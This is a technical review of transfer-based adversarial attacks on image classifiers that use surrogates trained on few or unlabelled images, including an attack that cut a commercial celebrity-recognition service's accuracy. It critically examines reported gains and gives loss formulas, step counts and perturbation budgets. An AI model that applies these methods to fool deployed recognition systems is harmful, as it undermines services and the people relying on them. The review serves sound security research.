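| None (clean images) | – | – | 87.55 | 87.55 |
| Small classifier | 20 | Yes | 81.29 | 81.64 |
| Plain autoencoder | 20 | No | 57.78 | 65.13 |
| Jigsaw | 20 | No | 46.04 | 54.41 |
| Rotation | 20 | No | 45.35 | 53.43 |
| Prototype, one decoder | 20 | Yes | 33.94 | 45.73 |
| Prototype, twenty decoders | 20 | Yes | 31.26 | 43.11 |
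| Pretrained ResNet-50 | 1.2 million | Yes | 36.26 | 39.24 |

The small classifier is nearly useless as a surrogate. The plain autoencoder, trained on the same number of images without their labels, lowers the victims' accuracy almost five times as much at the larger budget. The rotation surrogate lowers it by another 12 points. Since the plain, rotation and jigsaw surrogates share one architecture and training schedule, this gain is good evidence that the pretext task helps. The evidence that rotation beats jigsaw is weaker, because the two differ by 0.69 points on average, jigsaw was ahead on two of the eight victims, and one reviewer criticised the table for having no error bars.

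At a budget of 25.5, attacks from the rotation surrogate reduce accuracy by about 82% as much as attacks from the pretrained ResNet-50, and at 20.4 by about 71% as much. The surrogates trained on twenty images lose much of their effect when the budget shrinks, while the ResNet-50 loses only three points. Reviewers of Li and colleagues' paper suspected that people could see changes of this size, and Li and colleagues acknowledge in the supplement that moiré-like patterns may appear in images at 25.5.

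The comparison with ResNet-50 may also overstate how well the small surrogates perform. The paper describes the ResNet-50 attack as 300 steps of I-FGSM and mentions no ILA stage, whereas the attacks from the small surrogates used ILA. If the ResNet-50 attack did not use it, some of the apparent strength of training on twenty images comes from the attack procedure.

The twenty images also tell the attacker something about the victims, because they come from the same collection as the victims' training data and show the same classes. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) found in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* that attacks described as black-box often benefit unintentionally from such knowledge, for instance of the victim's training dataset or number of classes. The rules of the 2020 experiments allow images from the victim's domain, but the experiments don't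 show how well the attack works with twenty images from elsewhere.

### The prototype variant and the celebrity-recognition service

A third training method, which does use labels, gives the strongest results in the table. The attacker picks one dog image and one teapot image as prototypes and trains the autoencoder to output the prototype dog for every dog and the prototype teapot for every teapot. To do this, the network must tell the two classes apart. A version with twenty decoders has to reproduce twenty such pairs from the same features, which gives it more to learn from.

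This variant uses the same labels as the small classifier, but with one decoder it lowers the victims' accuracy to 33.94%, compared with 81.29% for the classifier. Having to produce a whole picture seems to discourage memorising, though the two surrogates also differ in architecture. The prototype model with several decoders classified new images with 73.12% accuracy, which is better than the ordinary classifiers but still modest for two classes. Labels do help when the training task is good, since the single-decoder prototype model beats rotation by about 11 points.

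With twenty decoders, the prototype attack beat the one through the pretrained ResNet-50 at the larger budget, but trailed it by almost four points at the smaller budget of 20.4.

The study's best-known result is an attack on Clarifai's commercial celebrity-recognition service. The attack cut the service's accuracy from 100% to 15.40% at a budget of 25.5, and to 33.67% at 20.4, using surrogates that had each seen only ten face pictures of two people. Attacks through Arcface, a face-recognition network trained on millions of images, lowered accuracy to 14.29% and 21.85% at the same budgets.

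The 15.40% figure probably comes from the prototype surrogates, not from those trained without labels. The results section does not name the variant, but the abstract gives the figure directly after describing attacks on the prototype models. Separate tests on open-source face-verification models also point that way, since the prototype surrogates with several decoders did best against one of the two victims. Rotation was the best of the label-free methods in those tests, and the jigsaw surrogates failed to learn, partly because shuffled tiles break up the structure of a face. The evidence for the label-free variants therefore comes mainly from the ImageNet table.

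### A new surrogate for every small batch

Li and colleagues train each surrogate for up to 15,000 steps on the image they want to perturb and a few others. They did not try to reuse a surrogate for kinds of objects absent from its training images. Even if one surrogate serves all twenty of its training images, the 5,000 test images require 250 surrogates and up to 3.75 million training steps. Each image then needs another 300 steps for the attack itself.

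This is manageable for an attacker who wants to alter a single photograph, but the work grows in proportion to the number of photographs, and collecting more of them does not reduce it. Training each rotation or jigsaw surrogate on more images did not obviously help. These surrogates seemed to transfer slightly better with fewer than twenty images, apparently because they then converged sooner within the fixed number of steps. The prototype models, however, kept improving when the researchers raised the number to 40.

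### One surrogate for all images

Later no-box methods mostly train a single surrogate on a somewhat larger set of images and use it for every attack image. *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) trained one ResNet-18 on 1,000 images from ImageNet's validation set. This takes about 4,000 training steps at the paper's settings, though a step takes a different amount of compute in the two studies.

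A network trained on so few images will have poor later layers, but its early layers, which detect edges and textures, can learn nearly as much from a few heavily altered pictures as from millions. Sun and colleagues therefore attack only the early layers, changing the image until its features there resemble those of a "guide" image with a different label. They also allow for small errors in the surrogate's weights. An error in a layer's weights has the same effect as some change to the layer's input, so at each step they add the small change they can find that most weakens the attack, and look for a perturbation that works despite it.

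Most of the benefit comes from the choice of layers. The seven victims classified 66.99% of the clean images correctly, and 50.31% after an attack on the whole small surrogate. Attacking only the early layers lowered this to 26.69%, and the correction for faulty weights lowered it further to 17.37%. The same basic attack through a surrogate trained on all of ImageNet lowered accuracy to 14.25%.

These results use a surrogate trained with labels, but Sun and colleagues also trained one by contrastive learning on unlabelled images and reached 18.08%, almost the same. Labels hardly matter here, perhaps because models learn much the same edges and textures whatever the training task. The attack still needs a guide image from a different class, as the 2020 attack did for its negatives. But among 1,000 images drawn at random from 1,000 classes, almost any other image belongs to a different class,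 so the attacker could pick one without knowing its label.

Sun and colleagues rely on an unsound comparison to claim a clear win over the 2020 method, with average victim accuracy of 17.37% after their attack and 29.29% after the older one. Their figures for the older method almost exactly match the published results of the labelled prototype variant, which were measured on different test images. The same seven kinds of victim averaged about 87% on those images before the attack. The older attack therefore lowered accuracy by more percentage points, about 58 compared with 50, but the newer one left a smaller share of the clean accuracy, 26% compared with 34%.

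In *AGS*, Wang, Guo and Wang (2024) also train one reusable surrogate without labels, on images that need not come from the victim's domain. They report attacks at least as strong as those using surrogates trained on all of ImageNet. Other researchers avoid training from scratch. *MF-CLIP* (2023) adapts CLIP, a public model trained on pictures and their captions, using images that don't overlap with the victims' training sets. *ZQBA* (Costa, Roxo and colleagues, 2025) reuses the internal representations of existing networks. Both methods depend on somebody else's large training run. CLIP is also not a label-free surrogate, because captions are a form of human annotation.

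The newest method in this line, *PGA* (2026), trains a small surrogate on 4,000 unlabelled images, then trains a generator against it that can attack each new image in a single pass. With so few images, contrastive training can collapse, where the network gives nearly every picture the same features. *PGA* counters this by making the training task harder in stages. With the same BIA generator, the average success rate on nine convolutional victims rose from 54.18% with a standard contrastive surrogate to 65.44% with this one. Improvements to the generator brought it to 71.39%, at a budget of 16. On five victims of other types, mostly vision transformers, the full method reached 47.50%. With only 2,000 training images, it reached 67.59% on the convolutional victims and 42.51% on the others.

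Paper Notes' summary of *PGA* (2026) includes a direct comparison with the older methods, but it seems to be machine-written and should be read with some caution. On the nine convolutional victims, it lists success rates of 37.87% for what appears to be the 2020 attack, 39.59% for Sun and colleagues' method, 50.26% for AGS and 71.39% for PGA. The first two rates are nearly equal, which fits the doubts about the 2022 comparison. The budget of 16 is also well below the 25.5 at which the 2020 attack did best.

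By these figures, PGA outperforms the rotation and jigsaw surrogates when the attacker has a few thousand images, but it has not been shown to work with twenty. Sun and colleagues did test sets that small, and with ten training images the labelled version of their attack still reduced the victim models' accuracy to 29.89%.

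## Adversarial pixel restoration

A rotation or jigsaw surrogate can still memorise its twenty training images. Malik and colleagues keep the autoencoder and pretext tasks of the 2020 no-box attack, but they also perturb the training images slightly and recompute the perturbation at every training step. They call the method adversarial pixel restoration. It borrows from adversarial training, a common defence in which a classifier learns to label perturbed images correctly. Here the attacker uses it to improve the surrogate, and the target output is the clean, upright image instead of a label.

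### One training step

Let $F$ be the autoencoder and $T$ the rotation or jigsaw shuffle. Each training step starts with a small attack on the autoencoder in its current state. The training program measures how badly $F$ restores the transformed image and looks for a nearby image $x'$ that makes the error larger:

$$\max_{x'}\; L_{\max}=\big\|F(T(x'))-x\big\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon_{\text{train}}$$

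The program takes a single gradient-sign step of 2/255, which equals the training budget $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$. The final attack has a separate budget of 25.5/255. Rotating and shuffling only move pixels, so the program could equally well transform the image before perturbing it.

Next, the autoencoder receives the transformed perturbed image and the transformed clean image, and has to restore the original from both:

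$$L_{\text{out}}=\big\|F(T(x'))-x\big\|^2+\big\|F(T(x))-x\big\|^2$$

A further term compares the features $E$ that the encoder computes for the two inputs:

$$L_{\text{feature}}=\big\|E(T(x'))-E(T(x))\big\|^2$$

A small step then updates the weights to lower $L_{\min}=L_{\text{out}}+\lambda L_{\text{feature}}$, with $\lambda$ set to 1. The encoder could minimize the feature term alone by giving every image the same features, which would be useless. $L_{\text{out}}$ prevents this because the decoder can't restore different images from identical features.

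A two-pixel image shows how the perturbation and the weights affect each other. Suppose the pixels are $(0.2,\,0.6)$, $T$ swaps them, and the autoencoder swaps them back but makes them 10% too dark. Its output is $(0.18,\,0.54)$, with a squared error of 0.0040. Lowering both input pixels by 0.01 darkens the output further and raises the error to 0.0056, so the gradient-sign step lowers them. If the autoencoder can only adjust its overall brightness, it restores the clean and perturbed images best by multiplying both pixels by about 1.01. Its output for the clean image is then slightly too bright, so the next perturbation raises the pixels.

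The autoencoder therefore can't succeed by learning one fixed set of altered pictures. It could still memorise each picture and recall it whenever the input is close enough, since a change of 2/255 leaves the picture easy to recognise. Malik and colleagues compared training losses as a check. An autoencoder that only had to reproduce its input learned to copy it, and its loss collapsed early. The loss under adversarial pixel restoration did not, which they take as a sign that the network keeps learning useful features for longer. A slowly falling loss could also just mean that the task is harder, so how well the attacks transfer is better evidence.

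Each step takes roughly three times as much computation as a step of the 2020 training, because the program runs the network forwards and backwards once to find the perturbation, then once each for the clean and the perturbed image. This is little computation for adversarial training, which often uses many attack steps per update. The commands that Malik and colleagues published with their code train each rotation surrogate for 2,000 steps, each jigsaw surrogate for 5,000 and each labelled-prototype surrogate for 15,000.

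### The reconstruction-error attack

Once the surrogate is trained, the attacker can maximise the same error again, this time with the full budget of 0.1 and with the weights fixed:

$$\max_{x'}\;\big\|F(T(x'))-x\big\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x'-x\|_\infty\le 0.1$$

The published commands run 200 steps of I-FGSM and then 100 steps of ILA. The objective involves no classes, so Malik and colleagues could use the same attack against classifiers, an object detector and a segmentation model.

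Unlike an attack on feature distance, this one can start at the clean image without random noise. The gradient there is zero only if the surrogate restores the image perfectly or if small changes to the pixels don't affect the error. In practice some error remains, and the gradient-sign step works even if the gradient is very small.

The attack loss of Li and colleagues is more different from this one than it may seem. With a single negative image $\tilde{x}$, raising that loss means raising $a-b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the squared distances from the surrogate's output $g(x')$ to the clean image and to the negative. In this difference the squared length of the output cancels:

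$$a-b = 2\,g(x')^\top(\tilde{x}-x)+\text{constant}$$

The 2020 attack therefore pushes the output in one fixed direction, for example from the clean dog towards the teapot. The reconstruction-error attack instead enlarges the surrogate's existing reconstruction errors, so it needs no second image and no knowledge of which images share a class.

It also passes a rotated or shuffled copy of the image through the surrogate, while the 2020 formula uses the unaltered image. If the program draws a new rotation at each step, this may help transfer in the same way that input diversity does.

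### Results with twenty images

For their main test, Malik and colleagues used the same 5,000 ImageNet images and the same budget as the 2020 study. They attacked seven of that study's eight convolutional victims, leaving out PNASNet, which had been the hardest to fool with the rotation and jigsaw surrogates. They also attacked four small vision transformers, two original ViTs and two of a variant called DeiT. The table gives average accuracy under attack at a budget of 25.5.

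| Surrogate | Labels in training | Convolutional, 2020 method (%) | Convolutional, new method (%) | Transformers, 2020 method (%) | Transformers, new method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | No | 43.27 | 26.87 | 51.57 | 41.08 |
| Jigsaw | No | 43.71 | 24.81 | 51.61 | 43.37 |
| Prototype, several decoders | Yes | 29.29 | 22.84 | 41.23 | 36.94 |

The new method gives a stronger attack in every row, and on every individual victim at this budget. The conference paper's abstract reports an improvement of 16.4%, which is the percentage-point drop in the victims' accuracy from 43.27% to 26.87%. The victims classify about 38% fewer images correctly than they did under the older attack. The work of Malik and colleagues also appeared in a master's thesis, whose abstract instead gives 18.9%, the corresponding drop for jigsaw.

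Labels matter much less after this change. On convolutional victims, the labelled prototype surrogates' lead over the label-free jigsaw surrogates fell from more than 14 points in the 2020 figures to two under the new method. Malik and colleagues claim that their label-free surrogates beat the labelled ones of 2020. On convolutional victims this is true on average, and the new jigsaw surrogates do better on all seven victims. On transformers, though, the new rotation surrogates are level with the 2020 prototype surrogates (41.08% against 41.23%), and the new jigsaw surrogates are behind them.

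The gains on transformers are also uneven. With jigsaw surrogates, the smaller ViT's accuracy falls from 36.62% under the 2020 method to 18.00%, but the smaller DeiT's falls only from 45.30% to 43.50%. The two ViT models account for 86% of the total improvement with these surrogates, so the average is a poor predictor of the result on another transformer.

At the stricter budget of 20.4, accuracy on the convolutional victims is 40.37% with the new rotation surrogates and 39.14% with the new jigsaw surrogates, compared with 51.39% and 52.13% for the 2020 method. The improvement is 11.0 points for rotation and 13.0 for jigsaw, down from 16.4 and 18.9 at the looser budget. On the smaller DeiT, the new jigsaw surrogates are slightly less effective than the old ones, leaving accuracy at 53.48% instead of 51.32%.

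### Better training or a better attack?

Malik and colleagues attribute these gains to the training. However, their figures for the 2020 method match Li and colleagues' published figures to the second decimal on every convolutional victim. They probably copied these figures, which is common practice, but then any other difference between the two studies could also have contributed to the gains.

The attack objective seems to be one such difference. Malik and colleagues write that they attacked the prototype surrogates with the loss and steps from 2020 to allow a direct comparison, but attacked the rotation and jigsaw surrogates by maximising the reconstruction error. The conference poster, *Adversarial Pixel Restoration as Pretext Task for Transferable Perturbations*, describes the attack in the same way. If this is right, both the training and the attack changed in the two label-free rows,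 and the 16.4 and 18.9 points measure their combined effect.

The code leaves some doubt about this. In Malik and colleagues' instructions, the fully unsupervised attack on rotation and jigsaw surrogates is off by default, and the command for the twenty-image setting doesn't turn it on. The default is presumably the 2020 loss. If the published figures come from the default, the comparison isolates the effect of the training much better, but the attack uses negatives from another class, so it isn't fully label-free and needs a little more information than the paper suggests. Otherwise, the gain has two possible causes, the training and the attack loss.

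One more run would mostly settle the matter by training a rotation surrogate without perturbations but attacking it through its reconstruction error. This should be easy, since the code has a switch that turns the perturbations off.

The prototype surrogates offer a cleaner comparison because both studies used the same attack loss with them. Adversarial training improved them by 6.45 points on convolutional victims and 4.29 on transformers, so it probably helps, at least for surrogates trained with labels. The effect on label-free surrogates could well be larger, because they started much weaker and had more room to improve, but the whole 16.4 points can't be attributed to training.

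### Which parts of the training matter

Malik and colleagues also ran ablations of the training, changing or removing one part at a time, with twenty images per surrogate and the seven convolutional victims. The ablations compare their own surrogates with each other, so they don't depend on the 2020 figures. The next table shows how the training budget affects accuracy under attack.

| Training budget | Rotation (%) | Jigsaw (%) | Prototype (%) |
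|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 26.87 | 24.81 | 22.84 |
| 4/255 | 27.86 | 27.77 | 22.30 |
| 8/255 | 34.01 | 35.94 | 24.04 |

For both label-free surrogates, the smallest budget works best. Raising it from 2/255 to 8/255 makes results 7 points worse with rotation and 11 points worse with jigsaw. The prototype surrogates are much less sensitive to the budget and do slightly better at 4/255. Malik and colleagues did not test budgets between 0 and 2/255, so the best value for rotation and jigsaw may be lower.

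More robust training makes a worse surrogate because the attacker has to fool the surrogate to get a useful perturbation from it. Malik and colleagues found that as the training budget grows, the loss changes less around each image, and the attacker finds it harder to increase the reconstruction error. A little of this smoothness may help transfer, as other researchers had found with slightly robust classifiers, but too much makes useful perturbations hard to find.

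Using stronger attacks during training makes the surrogates' own attacks less effective, apparently for the same reason. With four gradient steps per update instead of one, the victims' accuracy under attack from rotation surrogates rose from 26.87% to 30.9%. A single step therefore works better here and also takes less computation, which helps an attacker with little computing power.

The feature term makes a smaller but consistent difference. Without it, accuracy under attack is 29.62% for rotation, 27.13% for jigsaw and 23.98% for the prototype surrogates. Adding it lowers these figures by 2.75, 2.32 and 1.14 points. The paper's table lists the differences as 3.03, 4.59 and 0.84, which don't match the accuracies beside them. The rotation surrogates achieve most of their improvement over the 2020 figure of 43.27% without the feature term, so most of the improvement comes from restoring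 both versions of the image, perhaps together with the new attack objective.

Malik and colleagues also found that their attacks became stronger with longer training or more images per surrogate, while those of the 2020 method did not. They report that the method still works with only two images per surrogate, although the attacker would then have to train 2,500 surrogates to cover the 5,000 test images. Using more images is more practical, because if a surrogate keeps improving as it sees more of them, the attacker can train one on a large collection and use it for every attack.

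### One surrogate trained on paintings, photographs or comics

Malik and colleagues tried this with three unlabelled collections: 79,000 paintings, 40,000 photographs from COCO (a standard collection of everyday scenes) and 50,000 images from comic books. For each collection and pretext task, they trained a single autoencoder for 50 passes through the data and used it to attack the same 5,000 ImageNet images. They trained a second autoencoder with the 2020 method, here the same pretext task without perturbations. The table gives the average accuracy of the seven convolutional victims under attack at a budget of 25.5.

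| Pretext task | Training images | Without perturbations (%) | With perturbations (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | COCO | 28.56 | 23.31 | 5.25 |
| Rotation | Paintings | 27.83 | 17.75 | 10.08 |
| Rotation | Comics | 58.38 | 24.19 | 34.19 |
| Jigsaw | COCO | 43.93 | 31.28 | 12.65 |
| Jigsaw | Paintings | 44.07 | 33.42 | 10.65 |
| Jigsaw | Comics | 67.70 | 41.54 | 26.16 |

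This is better evidence for adversarial training than the twenty-image table. Li and colleagues never trained on these collections, so the figures without perturbations can't come from the 2020 study. The code's instructions also give a single, unsupervised attack command for all surrogates of this kind. The attack therefore appears to be the same in both columns. Adversarial training lowers the victims' accuracy in all six comparisons.

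The gain depends heavily on the data. For rotation on COCO, the collection most similar to ImageNet, it is about 5 points, and it falls to less than 3 at a budget of 20.4. The gain is much larger on comics, mainly because ordinary training does so badly there. Ordinary training may do badly because comics contain lettering, panel borders and flat areas of colour, which an autoencoder can learn to restore without learning features that matter for photographs. Malik and colleagues did not test this explanation.

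Training on a large collection also achieves much of the drop in accuracy without adversarial training. The rotation surrogate trained on paintings without perturbations reduces the victims' average accuracy to 27.83%, close to the 26.87% that adversarial pixel restoration achieves with twenty images. Combining the large collection with adversarial training reduces it to 17.75%, the lowest average in the study. This surrogate is trained without any ImageNet images, and the attacker needs to train only one network instead of 250.

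The jigsaw surrogates show the opposite pattern. With adversarial training, jigsaw surrogates trained on twenty images reach 24.81%, while those trained on the three large collections all stay at 31% or higher. The small surrogates have the advantage that their twenty training images include the image under attack. The larger collections seem to more than make up for losing this advantage with the rotation surrogates, but not with the jigsaw surrogates. More unlabelled data therefore does not guarantee a better attack, and the choice of pretext task matters more with large collections than with twenty images.

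Malik and colleagues conclude that paintings make the best training data. This is true for rotation, but for jigsaw the surrogate trained on COCO does slightly better. The painting collection is also the largest, so 50 passes through it give the surrogate about 4 million pictures, compared with 2 million for COCO and 2.5 million for comics. Training sets of equal size would be needed to tell whether the content of paintings helps.

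At the smaller budget of 20.4, the best of these surrogates, trained to undo rotations of paintings, reduces the accuracy of the convolutional victims to 30.48% and of the transformers to 42.04%. When the surrogate is trained without adversarial perturbations, the figures are 36.81% and 45.92%. The attack therefore transfers to transformers here too, but adversarial training accounts for only about 4 points of the drop in their accuracy.

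### Against a pretrained ResNet-50

Malik and colleagues did not compare their surrogates with an ordinary classifier trained on the victims' own data. Li and colleagues ran such a comparison with a pretrained ResNet-50, using the same test images and budget. That attack reduced the average accuracy of the seven victims that both studies share to 34.03%. Adversarial pixel restoration lowers it further, to 26.87% and 24.81% with the two pretext tasks on twenty unlabelled images, and much further, to 17.75%, with rotation on paintings.

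The result is striking for such small surrogates, but the ResNet-50 attack was weak. It used plain I-FGSM, apparently without ILA, and newer procedures achieve much higher success rates with the same kind of classifier. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, GRA more than doubled I-FGSM's success rate on VGG-16, at a smaller budget. A fair test would apply ILA, or another method of improving transfer, to both kinds of surrogate.

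The results behind these averages also vary widely between victims. Inception v3 still classifies 51.12% of images correctly when the attack comes from the ResNet-50, but only about 26% when it comes from either label-free surrogate. This victim accounts for half of the rotation surrogate's average lead over the ResNet-50 and 40% of the jigsaw surrogate's. The ResNet-50 attack is stronger than both label-free attacks on ResNet-152, a deeper network from the same family. An attacker who has a classifier similar to the victim may therefore do better using it.

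## Contrastive surrogates trained on large image collections

Malik and colleagues' autoencoders learn by restoring pixels. An attacker with a large image collection can instead use contrastive learning, which usually gives features better suited to recognising objects. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) compared ResNet-50 networks by freezing their convolutional layers and training a new ImageNet classifier on top of each. Accuracy was 44.4% with features from a rotation task, 69.2% with features from the contrastive method SimCLR, and 75.8% with features learned with labels.

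In 2023, Li and colleagues published CDTA, an attack that uses a contrastive surrogate, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs without labels. They used it to attack classifiers of comics, flowers, birds and food, and it outperformed competing attacks in most of their tests. But attacks from a standard contrastive surrogate transferred far worse than those from a classifier trained with labels, and CDTA's success depends on two changes to the training.

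### How SimSiam learns

CDTA starts from SimSiam, a training method that Chen and He (2020) introduced in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*. At each step, the training program makes two altered views of one photograph, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and passes both through the same feature extractor $h$. A small extra network $p$, the predictor, then tries to predict the features of one view from those of the other. Training maximises

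$$\tfrac12\Big[\cos\big(p(h(x_1)),\,\mathrm{const}(h(x_2))\big)+\cos\big(p(h(x_2)),\,\mathrm{const}(h(x_1))\big)\Big]$$

where cos is the cosine similarity and "const" means that the program treats those features as fixed numbers when it computes the gradient. In each term, only the side with the predictor learns.

The formula contains no other photographs, so nothing pushes the features of different images apart. An extractor that gave every image the same features would get a perfect score of 1 but be useless. Chen and He found that training produces such an extractor almost immediately if both sides learn. To measure the quality of the features, they trained a linear classifier on them with labels. Its ImageNet accuracy fell from 67.7% to 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes.

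Removing the predictor also reduced accuracy to 0.1%. Without it, the gradients of the two terms sum to half the gradient of the plain similarity between the two views, so holding one side fixed no longer changes the direction of learning. It is less clear why the full method avoids collapse. Chen and He hypothesize that it alternates between choosing target features for each image and training the extractor to match them.

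SimSiam suits an attacker with modest hardware because it works with small batches. Its accuracy stayed between 66.1% and 68.1% for batches of 64 to 2,048 images, whereas SimCLR, which unlike SimSiam pushes different images apart, needs batches of around 4,096 to work well. SimSiam still needs a lot of training. Chen and He's shorter runs go through ImageNet 100 times, or about 128 million images, compared with 4 million for the autoencoder trained on paintings.

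### Keeping colour and dropping fine detail

SimSiam trains the extractor to ignore whatever differs between the two views. If the program sometimes turns one view grey, a red tulip and its grey copy end up with similar features. Li and colleagues removed the alterations most closely tied to colour, such as conversion to greyscale. Their training diagram shows random cropping, mirroring and blurring as the remaining alterations.

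This could limit an attack. Suppose an extractor ignored colour completely and used only the grey value of each pixel, say 30% red plus 59% green plus 11% blue. All three weights are positive, so the gradient always has the same sign for a pixel's red, green and blue values, and a gradient-sign step would raise or lower all three by the same amount. It could make a yellow petal lighter or darker but could not push it towards orange, even if the victim relies on that difference. A real SimSiam extractor is not completely colour-blind, so this would only partly limit its attacks.

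Li and colleagues also placed a filter in front of the extractor during training, with the aim of making the extractor learn from the structure of the image. The filter uses a Fourier transform to split the image into slow and rapid variations across the picture, discards the rapid ones, and turns the rest back into an image. For example, in a row of four pixels with the values $(0.3,\,0.1,\,0.7,\,0.5)$, the most rapid variation is an alternating pattern of $+0.1$ and $-0.1$. Removing it leaves $(0.2,\,0.2,\,0.6,\,0.6)$, which keeps the step from dark to bright without the small differences within each pair of pixels.

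After training, they remove the filter and attack through an ordinary ResNet-50. The gradient then includes fine patterns of a kind absent from the extractor's training inputs, whereas the filter would have limited it to slow variations. They report no test with the filter left in, so it is unclear whether removing it helps.

### Disrupting several layers at once

The attack changes the image to maximise

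$$L=\sum_{l\in S}\frac{\|h_l(x')-h_l(x)\|_2}{\|h_l(x)\|_2}\;-\;\cos\big(h(x),h(x')\big)$$

where $h_l$ stands for the features at layer $l$ and $S$ is the set of layers under attack. Li and colleagues target the first three of ResNet-50's four main groups of layers and the extractor's final output.

Each fraction measures how far the features have moved relative to their original size. A change of 1 in a feature vector of length 5 counts as much as a change of 10 in one of length 50, so layers with large values don't dominate the sum. The cosine term lowers the similarity between the extractor's outputs for the clean and altered images, which is the reverse of the training goal. SimSiam trains the extractor to ignore crops, flips and blurs, and the attack searches for small changes that the extractor was not trained to ignore.

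The fractions come from an earlier attack, FDA+fd, which also had a term based on labels. That term requires a small additional classifier for each label, so Li and colleagues dropped it. They did not test the fractions and the cosine term separately.

The optimisation takes 30 steps of size 4 on the 0–255 scale, with a budget of 16:

$$x'_{k+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x'_k+\alpha\; G*\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla L(T(x'_k))\big)\big\}$$

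Here $T$ randomly crops, pads and resizes the image, and $G*$ denotes blurring with a 15 by 15 Gaussian kernel. Most attacks with smoothing blur the gradient before taking its sign, so every pixel still moves by a full step. CDTA blurs after taking the sign, so alternating neighbouring signs largely cancel, while regions with a single sign move by almost the full step. The perturbation therefore consists mostly of broad patches.

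### Sixteen victims trained from scratch

Li and colleagues trained victim classifiers on four image collections, which cover 86 classes of comic book, 102 kinds of flower, 400 bird species and 101 dishes. For each collection, they trained a ResNet-34, a DenseNet-161, an Inception v3 and a VGG-16 from scratch. Many such classifiers start from ImageNet weights, which would have given the victims features in common with the surrogate. The victims and the surrogate share no weights or training images, though ImageNet also contains photographs of birds and food.

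Each test used 500 random images and was repeated six times with different images. CDTA's average success rate was 83.8% on comics, 27.8% on flowers, 81.6% on birds and 94.2% on food. CDA, a generator attack, came second on all four collections, with 74.4%, 21.3%, 57.4% and 88.5%. The 11.45% improvement reported in the abstract is the average difference in percentage points, and more than half of it comes from the bird collection.

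CDTA's success rate varied widely between victims. On birds, it fooled Inception v3 on 54.9% of images and the other three classifiers on about 90%. On flowers, its success rate ranged from 15.8% on ResNet-34, slightly below CDA's 17.3%, to 40.0% on VGG-16. Flower photographs are much closer to ImageNet than comics are, so similarity to the surrogate's training images doesn't explain which victims are vulnerable.

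CDTA's standard deviations over the six repeats were at most 3.1 points. Choosing 500 images at random can by itself produce a standard deviation of up to 2.2 points, so the attack is fairly stable. But the repeats reused the same trained networks, so they don't measure how much the results would vary with a newly trained surrogate.

CDTA's lead may also be smaller than reported. Li and colleagues tuned the number and size of the steps on the same 16 victims, which an attacker in the strict cross-domain setting could not do. They also left out LTP, an earlier generator attack on features. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, LTP and CDA were the two most successful generator attacks on standard convolutional networks.

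CDA may also be a weaker baseline than it looks here. In tests on birds, cars and aircraft at a budget of 10, *Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports average accuracy under attack of 61.91% for CDA, 29.23% for BIA and 27.67% for LTP. The victims and budgets differ from those of the CDTA study, so both rankings may be correct. Still, outperforming CDA doesn't establish an advantage over generator attacks in general.

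### The same attack through three surrogates

These comparisons vary both the surrogate and the attack procedure. For instance, CDTA smooths its perturbations, while SSP and DR do not. To see what the surrogate contributes, Li and colleagues also tested three differently trained networks as surrogates, apparently using the CDTA attack on all of them. The table gives their success rates for each collection, averaged here over the four victims.

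| Surrogate | Labels in training | Comics (%) | Flowers (%) | Birds (%) | Food (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifier | Yes | 66.6 | 11.3 | 64.8 | 79.5 |
| Plain SimSiam | No | 26.1 | 6.7 | 17.8 | 40.9 |
| SimSiam with both changes (CDTA) | No | 83.8 | 27.8 | 81.6 | 94.2 |

CDTA, the modified version of SimSiam, is the best surrogate on all 16 victims, and plain SimSiam is the worst. The overall average success rates are 71.9% for CDTA, 55.5% for the classifier and 22.9% for plain SimSiam.

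Removing labels therefore did not help by itself. Li and colleagues' argument about overfitting to classes applies equally to plain SimSiam, yet its attacks fooled the victims less than half as often as the classifier's. Changing SimSiam's training then added 49 points, far more than the difference labels made.

CDTA's lead over the classifier is smaller, at 15 to 17 points on each collection, and part of it may come from an attack procedure that works poorly with the classifier. On flowers, the CDTA attack reached 11.3% through the classifier, while SSP reached 18.3% through what appears to be the same pretrained ResNet-50. Even the simple momentum attack reached 16.8%. Using the classifier's best reported attack on each collection reduces CDTA's lead to 13.5 points on comics and 9.5 on flowers, but leaves it unchanged on birds and food.

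Li and colleagues changed the colour alterations and added the filter at the same time, so the table can't show which change produced the gain, or whether it required both. Training two more surrogates, each with only one of the changes, would answer this.

The labelled classifier had neither the filter nor, presumably, the same set of alterations. Training it behind the filter might improve it just as much, in which case CDTA's advantage would have nothing to do with labels. This is a serious possibility, because Hermann and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared SimCLR with an ordinary classifier. SimCLR features relied less on texture, but a classifier trained with SimCLR's alterations relied on it even less. The ablation therefore shows that training without labels can produce a very good surrogate, but not that the surrogate is good because the labels were left out.

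The poor result for plain SimSiam also seems to conflict with Sun and colleagues' experiments, in which a contrastive surrogate did almost as well as a labelled one. The choice of layers may explain the difference. Sun and colleagues attacked only the early layers, while CDTA's objective also includes the later layers and the output, where plain SimSiam may differ most from the victim models. Attacking only the early layers of a SimSiam network would be an easy way to test this explanation.

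### Shape, texture and colour

Li and colleagues attribute SimSiam's failure to an imbalance between shape and texture. They argue that the strong alterations in standard contrastive training make the network rely too much on one and too little on the other, and that weaker colour alterations restore the balance. They did not measure shape or texture bias in any of their surrogates.

Other researchers have measured these biases with images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. A network's shape bias is the share of its decisions that match the shape, out of those that match either the shape or the texture. Hermann and colleagues measured a shape bias of 21.9% for a ResNet-50 trained with labels, 37.0% for SimCLR, and 40.4% for the classifier trained with SimCLR's alterations.

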